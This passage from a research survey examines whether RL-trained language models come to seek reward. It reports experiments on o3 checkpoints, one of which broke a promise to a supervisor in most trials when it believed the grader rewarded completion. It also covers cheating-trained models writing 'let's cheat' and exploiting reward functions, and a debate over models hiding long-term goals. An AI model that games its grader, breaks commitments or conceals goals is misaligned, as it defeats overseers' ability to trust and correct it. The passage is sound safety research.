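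The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each model on different documents. One copy's documents said that the grader (the program that scores the model's outputs) preferred one behaviour and that another authority, such as the developers, preferred its opposite. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. None of the documents showed an AI acting on them. The researchers counted a model as reward-seeking if each copy leaned towards the behaviour that its documents said the grader preferred.

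The method needs both authorities because, in earlier trials with one at a time, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured a certain coding style and inferred that the leadership favoured it too.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to o3 checkpoints from a training run without safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can complete the work only by using it. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

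In the 9% case, the documents also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task completed, so the late checkpoint usually passed up what its developers supposedly wanted. The documents may have made honesty more prominent in general, since both sets lowered the early checkpoint's rate of broken promises. That effect can't explain the difference between the two copies, because both read about honesty.

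The researchers repeated the test with harmless coding habits, such as using single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence grew during training relative to that of users, developers and EU law. The influence of those three relative to one another changed much less. The grader's growth was clear in two of the four main evaluations, but results were mixed in the other two, and all the evidence comes from a single training run.

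To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a known authority. The method usually identified that authority, but a model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader in three of four evaluations. A model that favours the grader might therefore have done so before its latest training, so changes between checkpoints are better evidence than any one model's bias.

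The results are strong evidence that this training run made o3 more responsive to what it believed its grader rewarded. They don't meet Turner's conditions, because adopting a coding style or keeping a promise doesn't interfere with the reward signal. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking also deliberately includes models that seek approval as a means to something else.

### Whether cheating becomes a general drive

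Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks where they could cheat. The training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists from 33 to 86 percentage points for GPT-OSS 120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. None of the cheats the models had learned appeared in the invented documents, so Højmark and colleagues infer that the models have a broad tendency to satisfy the grader.

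Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained the same two base models in varied coding environments that allowed cheating. They came to the more modest view that the models had learned a set of tricks and a slight preference for using them. Their models also cheated in some new environments, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" first. But a general drive for reward should raise cheating fairly evenly wherever there is reward to gain, and the increase was uneven. In a maze task, the models could have searched the file system for the reward function and exploited it. They usually didn't look, though exploiting it worked the few times they did.

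The two results are compatible if the drive operates mostly in situations that resemble training. Redwood's models showed their large shift on short programming tasks, where the grader's preference is easy to satisfy. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* similarly reports that learned exploits can transfer in "structured but limited ways". Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge that longer or better-tuned training might produce more consistent reward-seeking.

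Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Fable 5's representation of its grader changes the model's behaviour and lowers its reward in training. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that, before visible cheating begins, training on an exploitable reward strengthens a model's capacity to internalise that reward. An internal representation of the grader can therefore influence behaviour, but a model that sought approval only to protect another goal would also need one.

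In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a reader argued that a model with a hidden long-term goal wouldn't follow such an obvious hint, because doing so would reveal its misalignment. The reply was that developers rarely respond to this kind of misbehaviour with retraining that would remove a hidden goal, so following the hint may carry little risk for the model. If so, the behaviour is consistent with either a hidden long-term goal or valuing reward for its own sake. It is still unclear whether o3 valued reward intrinsically.

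### Versions of the claim

| Claim | Class it needs | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agents always pursue reward | Every trained policy | False: Gwern's network without inputs keeps choosing an arm that has stopped paying |
| Agents trained with policy gradients need not pursue reward | One example is enough | Established by the same network; the CoinRun agent is a more complex example |
| A model-free algorithm can train a policy that adapts to rewards by itself | Networks with memory that observe past rewards and train on changing tasks | Shown in experiments by Botvinick's group |
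| The system prefers a higher reward score to a better answer | Best-of-n systems, wherever the reward model's scores are wrong | Follows from the design |
| Policies follow a visible payoff at the task's expense | Policies trained with the payoff on display | Che and Wu's experiments in a simulated environment |
| Reinforcement learning makes a model more responsive to what it thinks its grader rewards | o3 during one training run, before safety training, mainly on coding tasks | Good evidence from Højmark and colleagues, but from a single run |
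| Training that rewards cheating creates a general drive for reward | GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 after such training | Disputed: a large shift on short coding tasks for GPT-OSS, but uneven cheating elsewhere |
| Reinforcement learning never leads a model to value reward intrinsically and above all else | Every policy trained with model-free policy gradients | Unresolved: current tests can't separate this motive from seeking reward as a means |
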